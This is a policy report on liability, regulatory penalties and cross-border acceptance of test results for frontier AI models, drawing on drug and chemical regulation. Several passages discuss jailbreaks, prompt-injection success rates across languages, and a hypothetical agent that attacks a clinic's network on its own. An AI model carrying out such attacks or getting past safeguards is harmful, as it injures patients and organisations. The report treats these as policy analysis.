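Suppose the developer adds a stronger filter after the attack on the clinic, and the injured patient sues. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as set out in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the patient generally can't use the new filter to prove negligence, a design defect or the need for a warning. Without such a rule, a company might delay a repair for fear that a jury would treat it as an admission of fault.

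The patient could still use the filter as evidence for other purposes. If the developer testified that a stronger filter was not feasible, the patient could point out that the developer installed such a filter two weeks later. The permitted uses listed in the rule's official notes, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 407*, include proving feasibility, if it is disputed, and impeachment, which means attacking a witness's credibility.

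According to *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, a legal reference work, the rule on remedial measures covers changes to safety devices, warnings, designs and company rules, but generally not studies carried out after an accident. If the developer reran the cyber test after the attack and found 5 successes in 10 with safeguards on, the court might exclude evidence of the new filter but admit the test result. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) notes that the rule does not define the measures it covers, and that this has led courts to different outcomes.

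Timing causes another difficulty for software. The rule does not cover measures that a company took before the injury, according to a note to North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*, a nearly identical state rule. Suppose attackers injure one patient in March and another in May, and the developer adds a filter in April. The rule would restrict evidence of the filter in the March case but not in the May case. If a company updates its model every few weeks, this could happen with many of its updates.

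These are federal rules, and state courts have their own. California has a similar rule, but its Supreme Court held in 1974 that the rule does not apply to strict liability claims over defective products, where the claimant does not have to prove carelessness.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, whether or not they were careless. It covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text implied a start one day later, but the EU has since corrected it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

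Software now clearly counts as a product, even when customers only use it through the cloud, and the directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also excludes mere information, so a claim over an agent that deletes someone's files looks simpler than a claim over a chatbot that gives a criminal written instructions.

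Models already on sale stay under the 1985 directive unless the developer substantially modifies them. Where no other safety rules define a substantial modification, it must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and must create or increase a hazard. Test results could help settle whether an update meets this definition. A claimant might cite a rise in the model's score from 4 of 10 to 8 of 10 after the update, though a difference that large could also be due to chance.

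Only people can claim under the directive, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner did not use for work.

The injured patient could therefore claim, but the clinic could not recover the cost of its ruined equipment or records. Someone who lost only money in the same attack would also have to rely on other laws.

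### Evidence, presumptions and the undiscoverable defect

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require a company to compile evidence or present it in an understandable form, so a developer might have to turn long test logs into something a judge could follow. According to Reed Smith, these rules may greatly expand access to evidence in countries with little tradition of discovery. In many member states, a company's communications with its in-house lawyers are not privileged.

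The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Several presumptions make this easier, though the developer can rebut each one.

| What happens in the case | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | A defect |
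| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption suits AI particularly well. The directive's preamble mentions machine learning as an example of complex technology, and the claimant does not have to explain how the system's workings make proof difficult.

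The patient would have a harder time showing that the invented model was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The preamble includes some misuse in foreseeable use, but its examples are distracted workers and children, not criminals who defeat safeguards on purpose. But a manufacturer cannot escape liability under the directive just because a third party contributed to the damage, and the preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a security weakness. Courts will have to decide whether a safeguard that criminals can talk their way past counts as such a weakness.

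If an agent attacked the clinic on its own, the claim would be stronger. The preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The 4 of 10 result would help show that the model was known to be capable of this behaviour. An unreleased prototype might not be covered, though, because a manufacturer is not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service.

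A developer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. A developer that stopped after ten runs could not use this defence if researchers already knew of a better test that would have exposed the flaw. The relevant knowledge includes what becomes available after release, for as long as the company controls the product, which includes the time it can still supply updates. If researchers published a new jailbreak six months after release, the defence would probably weaken from then on.

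The directive gives companies less protection for later improvements than Rule 407 does. A court cannot find a product defective solely because the company has since released an update. But the directive doesn't exclude the update as evidence, so a claimant could present it alongside the test results.

### Differences between member states

A directive has to become national law before a claimant can normally rely on it against a private company. By Reed Smith's count around August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished this step. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany passed its law in October and that the new rules apply there from 9 December. Austria had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). The patient's rights could therefore depend for a while on whether the clinic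 is in Germany or Austria.

Some differences will remain because the directive lets countries remove the defence for undiscoverable defects in certain circumstances, and Finland will continue to exclude it. The same test record could therefore support a successful defence in Germany but make no difference in Finland. Finland and Sweden also propose to make it easier to presume a defect when proof is difficult, although the directive does not expressly allow this.

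In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The directive would have helped claimants get evidence and prove causation in cases outside product liability, which could have included the clinic's claim. Those cases now depend on ordinary national law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while centre-right members argued that the AI Act is enough. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants an act that covers testing and development, which would close the gap for unreleased prototypes.

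### What regulators can fine

A regulator can seek a penalty even if nobody has been harmed, and the money does not go to victims. The amounts vary widely. The last column shows the maximum penalty in each case for the invented developer, which has revenue of $2 billion.

| Regime | Maximum penalty | For the invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About $60 million |
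| California | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The same |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Broadly similar to the other states | Broadly similar |
| US federal government | None specific to model tests | Depends on consumer law |
| UK | None specific to model tests | None |
| China | Orders to correct or suspend a service, plus penalties under other laws | Depends on the law broken |

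The developer would have to commit 60 violations in California to face fines as large as the EU's maximum. But the Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, so it would be interested in the same internal documents as a claimant's lawyers.

State penalties do not replace private lawsuits. In the version that Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* examines, New York's law gives victims no right to sue for violations. The patient could still bring an ordinary negligence claim and cite a broken promise in the developer's framework as evidence of carelessness.

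### Safety claims and consumer law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in 2026 it began to apply this power to AI safety. CBS News reported in October that the agency had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

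The FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If the invented developer advertised that its safeguards "prevent network attacks", ten failed attempts by the model would be a poor basis. A much safer claim would be that the model failed all ten attempts at one simulated attack.

A false claim must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do. A business might well care whether an agent could damage the company's network. It is less obvious that people choose a chatbot based on how well it resists criminals who want to attack others, so the FTC might struggle to apply consumer law to a false claim about that resistance.

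The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It more often gets an order restricting what the company does and says, and can seek penalties if the company violates the order. An order that required sound evidence for future safety claims could still affect how the company tests its models.

### When it pays not to look

Liability can discourage testing if a company is more likely to lose a case over a flaw it knew about. Suppose a free test has a 10% chance of finding a flaw in a model. Without a repair, the flaw has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm, for an expected harm of $5 million. A repair costs $3 million. The company has to pay for any harm that occurs in 20% of cases if it did not know about the flaw and in 80% if it did.

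A company that doesn't test faces an average liability cost of

$$0.10 \times 0.05 \times \$100\text{ million} \times 0.20 = \$100{,}000$$

A company that tests and finds the flaw will repair it, because the $3 million repair is less than the $4 million it would otherwise expect to pay. On average, testing costs the company 10% of $3 million, or $300,000. Testing would avert $500,000 of expected harm, for a net gain to society of $200,000, but the company saves $200,000 by not testing.

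If the company had to pay in 80% of cases whether or not it had tested, not testing would cost it $400,000, which is more than testing would cost. With these numbers, testing is cheaper whenever an untested company has to pay in more than 60% of cases, because a $3 million repair is 60% of the $5 million expected harm.

Under the Product Liability Directive, liability does not depend on what the company knew, but that alone is not enough to give companies a financial reason to fix defects. If claimants won only 20% of cases against tested and untested companies alike, neither kind of company would have such a reason. The directive's presumptions therefore matter a good deal, because they can raise the share of cases that claimants win. Even in the EU, a developer may still benefit a little from not testing, because it then has no bad result to disclose.

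### Changing the incentive

Lawmakers could require tests, give careful companies a safe harbour from lawsuits, or make test results privileged. The table applies simple versions of these ideas to the same numbers.

| Rule | Cheapest choice for the company | Average cost to the company | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability in 20% of cases if unknown, 80% if known | Don't test | $100,000 | $500,000 |
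| Liability in 80% of cases either way | Test and repair | $300,000 | None |
| A duty to test, with an expected fine above $200,000 | Test and repair | $300,000 | None |
| Immunity for any company that tests | Test but don't repair | Nothing | $500,000 |
| Privileged results, so liability stays at 20% | Don't test, or test but don't repair | $100,000 | $500,000 |

A duty to test works in this example if the company expects to pay more than $200,000 for ignoring it. With a maximum fine of $1 million, as for a violation in California, the chance of paying it would have to exceed 20%. With a $60 million fine, a chance of about 0.33% would be enough. But a company could comply by running a test that was unlikely to find anything, so the duty would need a minimum standard of elicitation.

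The effect of a safe harbour depends heavily on its conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that private bodies, under government supervision, certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse. If certification required developers to fix the problems they found, it could encourage both testing and repair. However, a patient injured through misuse of a certified model might have no claim against its developer. A weak certifier would make this worse by granting protection for little effort.

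The case for privilege is that engineers will look harder for flaws and write more frankly if their reports can't be used in court. Since 2005, US hospitals have had a similar privilege for some of the safety information they share with specialised bodies. In the example, privilege prevents no harm, because it removes both the reason to avoid the test and the legal pressure to repair the flaw. This is probably too pessimistic, since companies also repair flaws to protect their reputation, but it suggests that any privilege should be narrow. It could protect engineers' opinions while leaving scores, logs and repair decisions available to claimants.

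Strict liability would do the most to remove the reward for ignorance. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that US tort law already provides for this in its rules on ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because nobody can fully remove the risk it poses to digital infrastructure. If a court agreed, the 0 of 10 result would no longer serve as proof of reasonable care, while the 4 of 10 result might help to show that the activity was ultrahazardous. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that such a rule might not work and could curtail open-source development. It might also push AI companies into competing with their own customers.

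Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. Under that proposal, a result like 4 of 10 could determine whether the framework covers a company. Companies that run their own tests would then have a new reason to test weakly.

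## How drug regulators accept clinical trial data from abroad

An AI developer that tests a model for its Californian framework may have to test it again to satisfy the EU code. Drug companies used to face this problem on a larger scale, because regulators often made them repeat foreign clinical trials on local patients. Today a company can often use the same trials to apply for approval in the US, the EU and Japan, although each regulator still makes its own decision.

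The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and their counterparts elsewhere agree on how companies should run trials, but none of them promises to approve a drug that another has approved. This is data acceptance, in which an authority uses test data from abroad but reaches its own conclusion.

### Common rules for running trials

The shared rules come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and the drug industry write guidelines together. Its guideline on good clinical practice, known as E6, dates from 1996. The stated aim of the latest version (ICH, 2026) is a unified standard that helps regulators accept each other's trial data. E6 covers matters such as ethics review, informed consent, trial protocols and record-keeping. A regulator in Tokyo can therefore know a good deal about how doctors in Texas ran a trial. E6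 does not specify how much benefit is enough for approval.

Under US law, a company does not need the FDA's permission to run a trial abroad. To use the data later, however, the investigators must have followed good clinical practice, and the FDA must be able to validate the data through an on-site inspection, according to a presentation from University of Maryland CERSI. Until 2008, the US rule referred to the Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of ethical principles for medical research. FDA's *Foreign Clinical Studies Not Conducted Under an Investigational New Drug Application* (2008) replaced that reference with good clinical practice, which also sets standards for data integrity.

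The conditions are stricter when a company has only foreign data. Under section 314.106 of the federal drug regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, the FDA may approve such an application if:

- the data apply to the US population and US medical practice;
- investigators of recognised competence carried out the studies;
- the FDA can consider the data valid without an inspection, or can validate them through an inspection or other appropriate means.

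A flawless trial can still fail the first condition, because patients or medical care may differ in the US.

### Bridging studies

ICH's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), known as E5, covers regional differences that can affect whether foreign trial results apply locally. It uses "ethnic factors" broadly, to include culture, environment and medical practice as well as genetics and physiology. If a regulator doubts that foreign results apply locally, the company may have to run a bridging study in the new region to check whether they do. This study is usually much smaller than the original trial programme.

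How much bridging a drug needs depends on how sensitive it is to these factors. A drug is more likely to be sensitive if a small change in dose has a large effect, or if the body clears it with an enzyme that varies genetically between people.

| Situation | What the new region usually needs |
|---|---|
| The drug is insensitive and medical practice is similar | No bridging study |
| The drug is sensitive and the populations differ, but doctors know this type of drug and practise similarly | A small controlled study of the drug's effect on the body |
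| The right dose is in doubt, the type of drug is unfamiliar or medical practice differs | A controlled clinical trial |

If the bridging study finds similar effects, the regulator can use the foreign data. If local patients need a different dose to get the same effect, the regulator may still use the data with the dose adjusted. If the study fails to confirm that the drug is safe and effective, the company needs further trials. In most cases, one successful bridging study should be enough.

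Safety can require more patients than efficacy does. E5 estimates that it takes about 300 patients to assess serious side effects that occur in around 1% of people. With 300 patients, the chance of seeing at least one such case is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

E5 does not lower the new region's standards. It only helps regulators decide when foreign data can meet them.

### One trial for several regulators

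Companies can avoid much of this bridging by including several regions in the original trial. ICH's *General principles for planning and design of multi-regional clinical trials* (2017), known as E17, describes how to run a trial in several regions under a single protocol. Every site must follow E6 and be open to inspection. The company should consult the regulators while planning the trial, and no single region should dominate enrolment.

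The regulators should ideally agree in advance on the primary endpoint, the main outcome that decides whether the drug worked. If they have good reasons to disagree, the protocol can include a separate endpoint for each. In trials meant to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, regulators may also disagree about how much worse is acceptable. The company should then recruit enough patients to satisfy the strictest regulator.

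E17 treats a region mainly as a stand-in for other differences. If a drug works best in severe cases and one country has more of them, the drug will appear to work better in that country even though nationality has no effect. A trial across several regions can reveal this, whereas regulators comparing separate national trials might disagree about why the results differ.

### Good data that did not carry over

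Sintilimab is a checkpoint inhibitor, a type of drug that helps the immune system attack tumours. The Chinese company Innovent and its US partner Eli Lilly sought US approval for it as a lung cancer treatment, using a randomised trial conducted entirely in China. Patients who received sintilimab with chemotherapy went longer before their cancer worsened, according to Healio's *FDA committee calls for more research into lung cancer therapy* (2022).

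On 10 February 2022, the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies behind a drug tested in a single foreign country should have to run more trials, to show that the results applied to US patients and US medical practice, before the agency made its decision (Morrison Foerster, *FDA’s Loud and Clear Message*). *FDA officials, advisors cast doubt on foreign-only clinical strategy* (Mezher, 2022) quotes the agency as saying that the central issue was whether the foreign data applied to Americans. The drug's benefits and risks were secondary to that issue.

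The FDA objected that the sintilimab trial did not reflect the racial diversity of the US, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Nixes Approvals Based Only on Foreign Data*. It also wanted a comparison with a checkpoint inhibitor already on the US market and evidence on how long patients lived. These objections concern medical practice more than biology. American patients could already get a similar drug, so it was no longer very useful to know that sintilimab plus chemotherapy worked better than chemotherapy alone.

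The companies had some reason to feel unfairly treated. They said their trial followed E5, and Innovent had relied on 2019 comments by Richard Pazdur, the FDA's top cancer official. Citeline's *Casualty Of Change?* reports that Pazdur said the agency's thinking had since evolved. But CancerNetwork's *FDA’s ODAC Cites Need for Additional Research for Sintilimab Combo* reports that the FDA had also told the companies they would need to show how the Chinese patients represented American ones. In March 2022, the agency declined to approve the drug and recommended a multi-regional trial. Following a shared guideline helps a company but does not oblige the regulator to accept its data.

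### Opposite conclusions from the same data

Regulators disagreed about what the data on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab meant. Its developer, Biogen, stopped two large, nearly identical trials in 2019 because an early analysis predicted failure. Later analysis of fuller data showed that patients on the high dose declined about 22% more slowly than those on placebo in one trial, but not in the other. In both trials, the drug reduced amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain that are a mark of the disease.

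The FDA granted accelerated approval to aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, in June 2021. It reasoned that clearing plaques was reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, and required another trial to confirm the benefit. In December 2021, the EMA's expert committee recommended refusal. It said nobody had established a link between clearing plaques and patients getting better, the two trials conflicted, and some patients' brain scans showed swelling or bleeding. Biogen withdrew its EU application in 2022, before a final decision, and discontinued the drug in 2024.

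Both agencies accepted that the drug reduced plaques but disagreed about what to infer from that. Regulators could disagree in the same way about the hypothetical cyber result, because a simulated attack is a proxy for real-world harm, much as plaque reduction was a proxy for slower decline.

### How often regulators agree

Such splits are rare among drugs that reach a final decision at both agencies. Kashoki and colleagues, a team of FDA and EMA officials, compared decisions on 107 new drug applications from 2014 to 2016. *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the agencies agreed more than 90% of the time. After resubmissions and appeals, they disagreed about only two drugs, which the EMA had approved and the FDA had not.

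When the FDA and EMA differed on approval, type of approval or permitted use, the most common reason was that they reached different conclusions about how well the drug worked. The next most common was that they had received different clinical data. Companies often applied to the FDA first, so the EMA received later and more complete results. When the FDA approved a drug on the second attempt, it usually did so with data that the EMA had already received during its first review.

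One of the two final disagreements concerned ataluren (brand name Translarna), a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease. The EMA later recommended against renewing the drug's authorisation because further evidence had not confirmed that it worked (EMA, *Translarna*). The FDA's caution looks justified in this case.

Agreement is weaker on more detailed or earlier judgements.

- *Discrepancies in the therapeutic indications granted* examined 36 new cancer drugs approved around 2020 to 2022 and found notable differences between the EU and US in the permitted use of 42% of them.
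- Kim, Urushihara and colleagues (2026), in *FDA first to global follow-on*, studied cancer drugs that first won expedited approval in the US. In 24 cases, the EMA relied on the same main trials as the FDA, but it defined the relevant patients differently in 16 of them and used a different data cut-off date in 21.
- *Considering Global Development?* looked at requests for special support for promising drugs. The agencies agreed on 112 of 176 requests, or about 64%. Two agencies that each decided by coin toss would agree about half the time.

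In 51 of the 58 split decisions on special support that the study examined in detail, both agencies had received the same data, so different evidence does not explain most of the disagreements. Some of these splits came from programme rules or from the treatments already available in each region.

Judgements about AI risk probably resemble these early decisions more than final drug approvals. Officials have to judge what a model might do in the world from limited evidence, and their laws require them to assess different things. AI regulators would therefore probably agree less often than the figure of over 90% suggests, even if they all accepted the same tests.

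That figure may partly reflect regular contact between the two agencies, as well as common rules for trials. The EMA describes joint working groups and forums in which the agencies share information, and suggests that these may help align their decisions.

Simple counts of approvals can make regulators seem to disagree more than they do. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) found 185 new drugs from 2013 to 2023 that only the FDA had approved and 42 that only the EMA had, but companies may never have submitted many of these to the other agency. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) examined 814 US approvals of treatments for rare diseases and found that 271 had no EU authorisation by the end of 2023. The EMA had refused only 9 of these. Companies had apparently never applied for most of the others, perhaps for commercial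 reasons.

The same caution would apply to AI. If a model is on sale in the US but not in the EU, European officials may have objected to a test result, or the company may have chosen not to launch there.

### Relying on another regulator's assessment

Some regulators go further than accepting foreign data and use another authority's assessment as a main input to their own decision, a practice called reliance. Under the UK's International Recognition Procedure, which began in January 2024, a company can ask the British medicines regulator to rely on an approval from one of several trusted authorities, including those of the US, the EU, Japan and Australia. The British regulator can still refuse the application. It aims to decide within 60 days for simpler cases and 110 days for others.

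Australia has a similar arrangement. Kim and colleagues found that its regulator fully matched the FDA's approach in 5 of 18 cancer drug approvals, which they consider consistent with direct reliance on the FDA's review. Those five reviews took a median of 394 days, compared with 382 for the others. The sample is very small, but it suggests that reliance does not automatically save time.

A country that relies on another authority's decisions also inherits its mistakes, and the choice of authority can decide whether a drug is approved. In late 2021, a country would have had grounds to approve aducanumab if it relied on the FDA, but to refuse it if it relied on the EMA. Mutual recognition, in which authorities treat each other's work as equal to their own, is even more demanding than reliance. Drug regulators use it mainly for factory inspections.

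Governments have few foreign assessments of AI models to rely on. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI do not approve models, and model reports under the EU code are confidential. Another government could use a score published by one of the institutes, but that would be data acceptance, and the government would still have to decide for itself whether the model was safe enough.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

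The drug system depends on several conditions that AI evaluations only partly meet.

| | Clinical trials | Evaluations of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Usually the same drug for years | New versions, sometimes under the same name |
| Population | Patients with a defined condition | Anyone who gets access, for almost any purpose |
| Endpoint | Often agreed in advance, such as survival | Varies by company, test and law |
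| Inspection | Trial sites and records open to regulators | Mostly on terms the developer accepts; the Commission can demand access to models on the EU market |
| Opponent | Usually none | People who look for ways past the safeguards |

The most serious problem may be that AI models change. A later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK institute's cyber range twice as often as an earlier one. Drugs can change too, and makers of biological medicines have to show that a product remains comparable after they change how they manufacture it. But those changes are meant to leave the medicine's effects unchanged. Developers usually update a model to make it more capable, so an old result may understate what the new version can do.

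A drug's label states who should take it, for what condition and at what dose, and trials test roughly that use. Doctors also prescribe drugs for other purposes, but regulators do not treat the original trial as proof that those uses are safe. A general-purpose model has no comparable label, and its users may connect it to new tools that make it more dangerous than the version testers saw, even if its parameters stay the same.

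Unlike tumours treated with a drug, attackers can deliberately look for ways around a model's safeguards, and a method that one person publishes can soon be available to everyone. Antibiotics are the closest medical parallel. Bacteria evolve resistance, so regulators and laboratories keep testing them long after a drug is approved. Safeguards also need repeated testing, probably at much shorter intervals.

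Writing common rules also takes time. According to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*, ICH members endorsed a draft annex to E6 on newer types of trial in November 2024, and the final annex takes effect in the EU on 15 January 2027. When the draft appeared, AI institutes were comparing how well Llama 3.1 405B did school maths. Models were completing simulated network attacks well before that 2027 date. An AI guideline would therefore have to set general principles, as E6 does, and leave particular benchmarks to documents that officials can update quickly.

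AI evaluations are much easier to repeat than clinical trials, because a developer can give two institutes identical copies of a model, while a trial can't start again with the same patients in the same condition. If the institutes also use the same tasks and settings, they can often repeat a test in days without putting patients at risk. Uplift studies are an exception, because their participants' skills and resources may differ between countries.

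### What an AI bridging study might look like

A bridging evaluation would be a small test of whether a result from one jurisdiction holds in another. As with drugs, some results would need one more than others. The invented model's 4 of 10 result without safeguards should carry over well, because a simulated network behaves the same way in Tokyo as in Washington. Its closest equivalent is a drug insensitive to ethnic factors. A regulator might still want a local test if companies in its country used networks very different from the simulated one.

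Results from tests with safeguards on are more sensitive because they can depend on the language used. In the AI institutes' second joint exercise, prompt injections against one model succeeded more than twice as often in Japanese as in English. A regulator in Japan would therefore have good reason to doubt an English-only test.

Suppose American testers send the hypothetical model 300 prompt injections in English, and 78 of them (26%) succeed. Japan's institute wants to know whether the result also holds for Japanese users. It tests the same version with the same settings, using 300 matching prompts written by native Japanese speakers. People grade the answers because the AI judge in the joint exercise was too lenient in Japanese.

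The institute decides in advance that it will accept the American result if it can be reasonably confident that the Japanese success rate is less than 10 percentage points higher. With $n$ prompts in each language and success rates $p_J$ and $p_E$ for Japanese and English, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

$$(p_J - p_E) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_J(1-p_J) + p_E(1-p_E)}{n}}$$

| Successful attacks in Japanese | Difference from English | What the institute does |
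|---|---|---|
| 84 of 300 (28%) | 2 points (−5 to 9) | Accepts the American result |
| 99 of 300 (33%) | 7 points (about 0 to 14) | Tests more prompts |
| 192 of 300 (64%) | 38 points (31 to 45) | Rejects the American result for Japanese |

In the last case, the developer could add a filter for Japanese prompts and ask for another test. If the success rate then fell to 28%, the American result would apply to the filtered version, much as regulators can accept foreign drug data with a different dose. The institute would need new prompts for the second test, since the developer might have tuned the filter to the first 300.

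The 10-point margin is a policy choice, and another regulator could reasonably pick a stricter one. A successful bridging evaluation would show only that the safeguards work about as well in Japanese as in English, so a regulator that considered a 26% success rate too high could accept the American data in full and still object to the model.

The result would also go out of date quickly. If someone published a new jailbreak that worked only in Japanese, the institute would have to run the comparison again, even though the model and its English score had not changed.

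## How mutual recognition agreements carry test results across borders

If Japan's AI institute accepts an American score after a bridging evaluation, it accepts only that result for that model. Authorities can also agree in advance to accept a whole class of foreign results, as long as the testing meets certain conditions. Governments have made such agreements for chemicals, telephones, drug factories, security software and aircraft. The agreements differ most in what each side accepts.

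| What authorities accept | Example | What the receiving country still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | OECD system for chemicals | How dangerous the chemical is and whether to allow it |
| Laboratory reports | EU-US agreement on telecoms equipment | The rules that the laboratory tests against |
| Inspections | EU-US agreement on drug factories | Whether to approve the drug |
| Certificates | Common Criteria for IT security | Whether the product suits a particular use |
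| Final approvals | Australia and New Zealand, for most goods | Very little, apart from agreed exceptions |

Under most mutual recognition agreements, each country keeps its own rules and only recognises that certain foreign laboratories are competent to test against them (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016, *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*). For example, a recognised American laboratory can test a telephone against European rules, and the EU then lets the telephone in without testing it again.

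Under an AI agreement of this kind, an American evaluator would test the invented model to the standard of the EU code, and the AI Office would accept the report. The developer might still need a different test for its Californian framework. These agreements do not change the rules, and Correia de Brito and colleagues think that differences between rules cause most of the cost of technical trade barriers.

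Recognising another country's final approvals is much rarer. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two examples for goods, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Goods that a company may legally sell in either Australia or New Zealand may generally be sold in the other. The two countries had traded on preferential terms since 1922 and assume that their laws protect people about equally well. Even so, they permanently exempt medicines, hazardous substances and industrial chemicals from the arrangement. Governments that won't automatically accept each other's approvals of hazardous chemicals are unlikely to accept approvals of an AI model that can attack computer networks.

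### The duty to accept chemical data

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run a system for sharing chemical safety data since 1981. The system is binding, unlike the ICH's drug guidelines, which leave each regulator free to reject foreign data. According to the OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data*, OECD decisions bind every member that did not abstain from adopting them.

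The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) relies on two sets of rules. More than 160 test guidelines describe how to run particular tests, such as those for a chemical's health effects or its breakdown in the environment. The principles of good laboratory practice cover how a laboratory plans, runs, records and archives its studies, whatever the test.

Good laboratory practice makes one named person, the study director, responsible for the whole study. The director signs a written plan, and the laboratory must keep its raw data. Quality assurance staff who take no part in the study check that the laboratory is following the principles. The laboratory also keeps a master schedule that tracks all its studies. A similar record of AI test runs would make selective reporting harder, because an inspector could compare it with the developer's report and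 ask about any missing runs.

The OECD sets three conditions for the duty to accept a study:

- the laboratory followed the test guidelines and good laboratory practice;
- a national monitoring programme has inspected the laboratory;
- the OECD has successfully evaluated that monitoring programme.

If a study meets all three, the other countries in the system must accept its data. *Selection and use of GLP test sites located outside the UK*, a British guidance document, points out that they need not accept data from a laboratory that the national authority does not periodically inspect.

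Countries that accept each other's test results remain free to judge the hazard themselves. Suppose two countries receive the same study, which found liver damage in rats at a certain dose. One might ban the chemical, while the other might allow it for trained workers who wear gloves. Neither can demand a repeat of the study just because a foreign laboratory ran it. Each country also decides which tests it requires. Under this approach, authorities would have to accept that the invented model completed the attack in 4 of 10 runs, but they could still disagree about whether it was too dangerous to sell.

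The OECD system covers the organisation's 38 members and seven other countries. According to the OECD, a non-member first agrees to accept the others' data, but they do not have to accept its data until its monitoring programme passes an evaluation. Evaluating each country once, centrally, takes 45 assessments, whereas 1,980 would be needed if each country had to assess the other 44 separately.

The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the organisation's whole chemical safety programme saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year, after costs, although the OECD web page *Testing of chemicals* credits the full amount to data acceptance. The 2019 estimate is 75% higher than the one for 2010, but only about 40% higher without the roughly €61 million from biocides, which the earlier estimate left out. The 2019 estimate excludes savings for drug companies,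 which often use the same laboratory rules for tests that don't involve patients.

The OECD has changed the test guidelines almost every year. In 2018, its governing council let the committee responsible for chemicals amend them directly, since the changes are purely technical. AI benchmarks would need at least as much upkeep.

### How authorities check laboratories

Many other agreements rely on accreditation instead of government inspection. An accreditation body checks, usually against an international standard, that a laboratory has the staff, equipment and procedures to carry out particular tests competently. Accreditation bodies also review each other's work, which gives a regulator some reason to trust a foreign laboratory it has never inspected.

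Correia de Brito and colleagues describe how the EU tries to stop laboratories from seeking out a lenient accreditor. Each member state has a single accreditation body, which operates on a non-profit basis and does not compete with the others. Certification companies can then compete across the EU, because they have all met the same standard. The US allows several accreditation bodies but expects them to submit to peer review.

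Accreditation can also support recognition without a treaty. In one scheme for electrical products, certification bodies from 57 national members of an international standards organisation accept each other's test reports. Governments can build on such networks too. The EU's trade agreement with Canada relies on accreditation for many kinds of product, so officials do not need a long process to approve each foreign laboratory.

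### What worked in the 1998 EU-US agreement

The EU and the US signed a mutual recognition agreement covering six sectors in May 1998. Its preamble, in NIST's *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998), says that recognition must give each side as much assurance as its own procedures would. Correia de Brito and colleagues followed what happened in each sector.

| Sector | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
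| Telecoms equipment | In use since December 2000 | A global market, increasingly based on international standards |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (limits on electronic interference) | In use since December 2000 | Relatively light rules |
| Pleasure boats | In use from June 2000 to 2006 | The EU added rules on noise and emissions, which the agreement did not cover |
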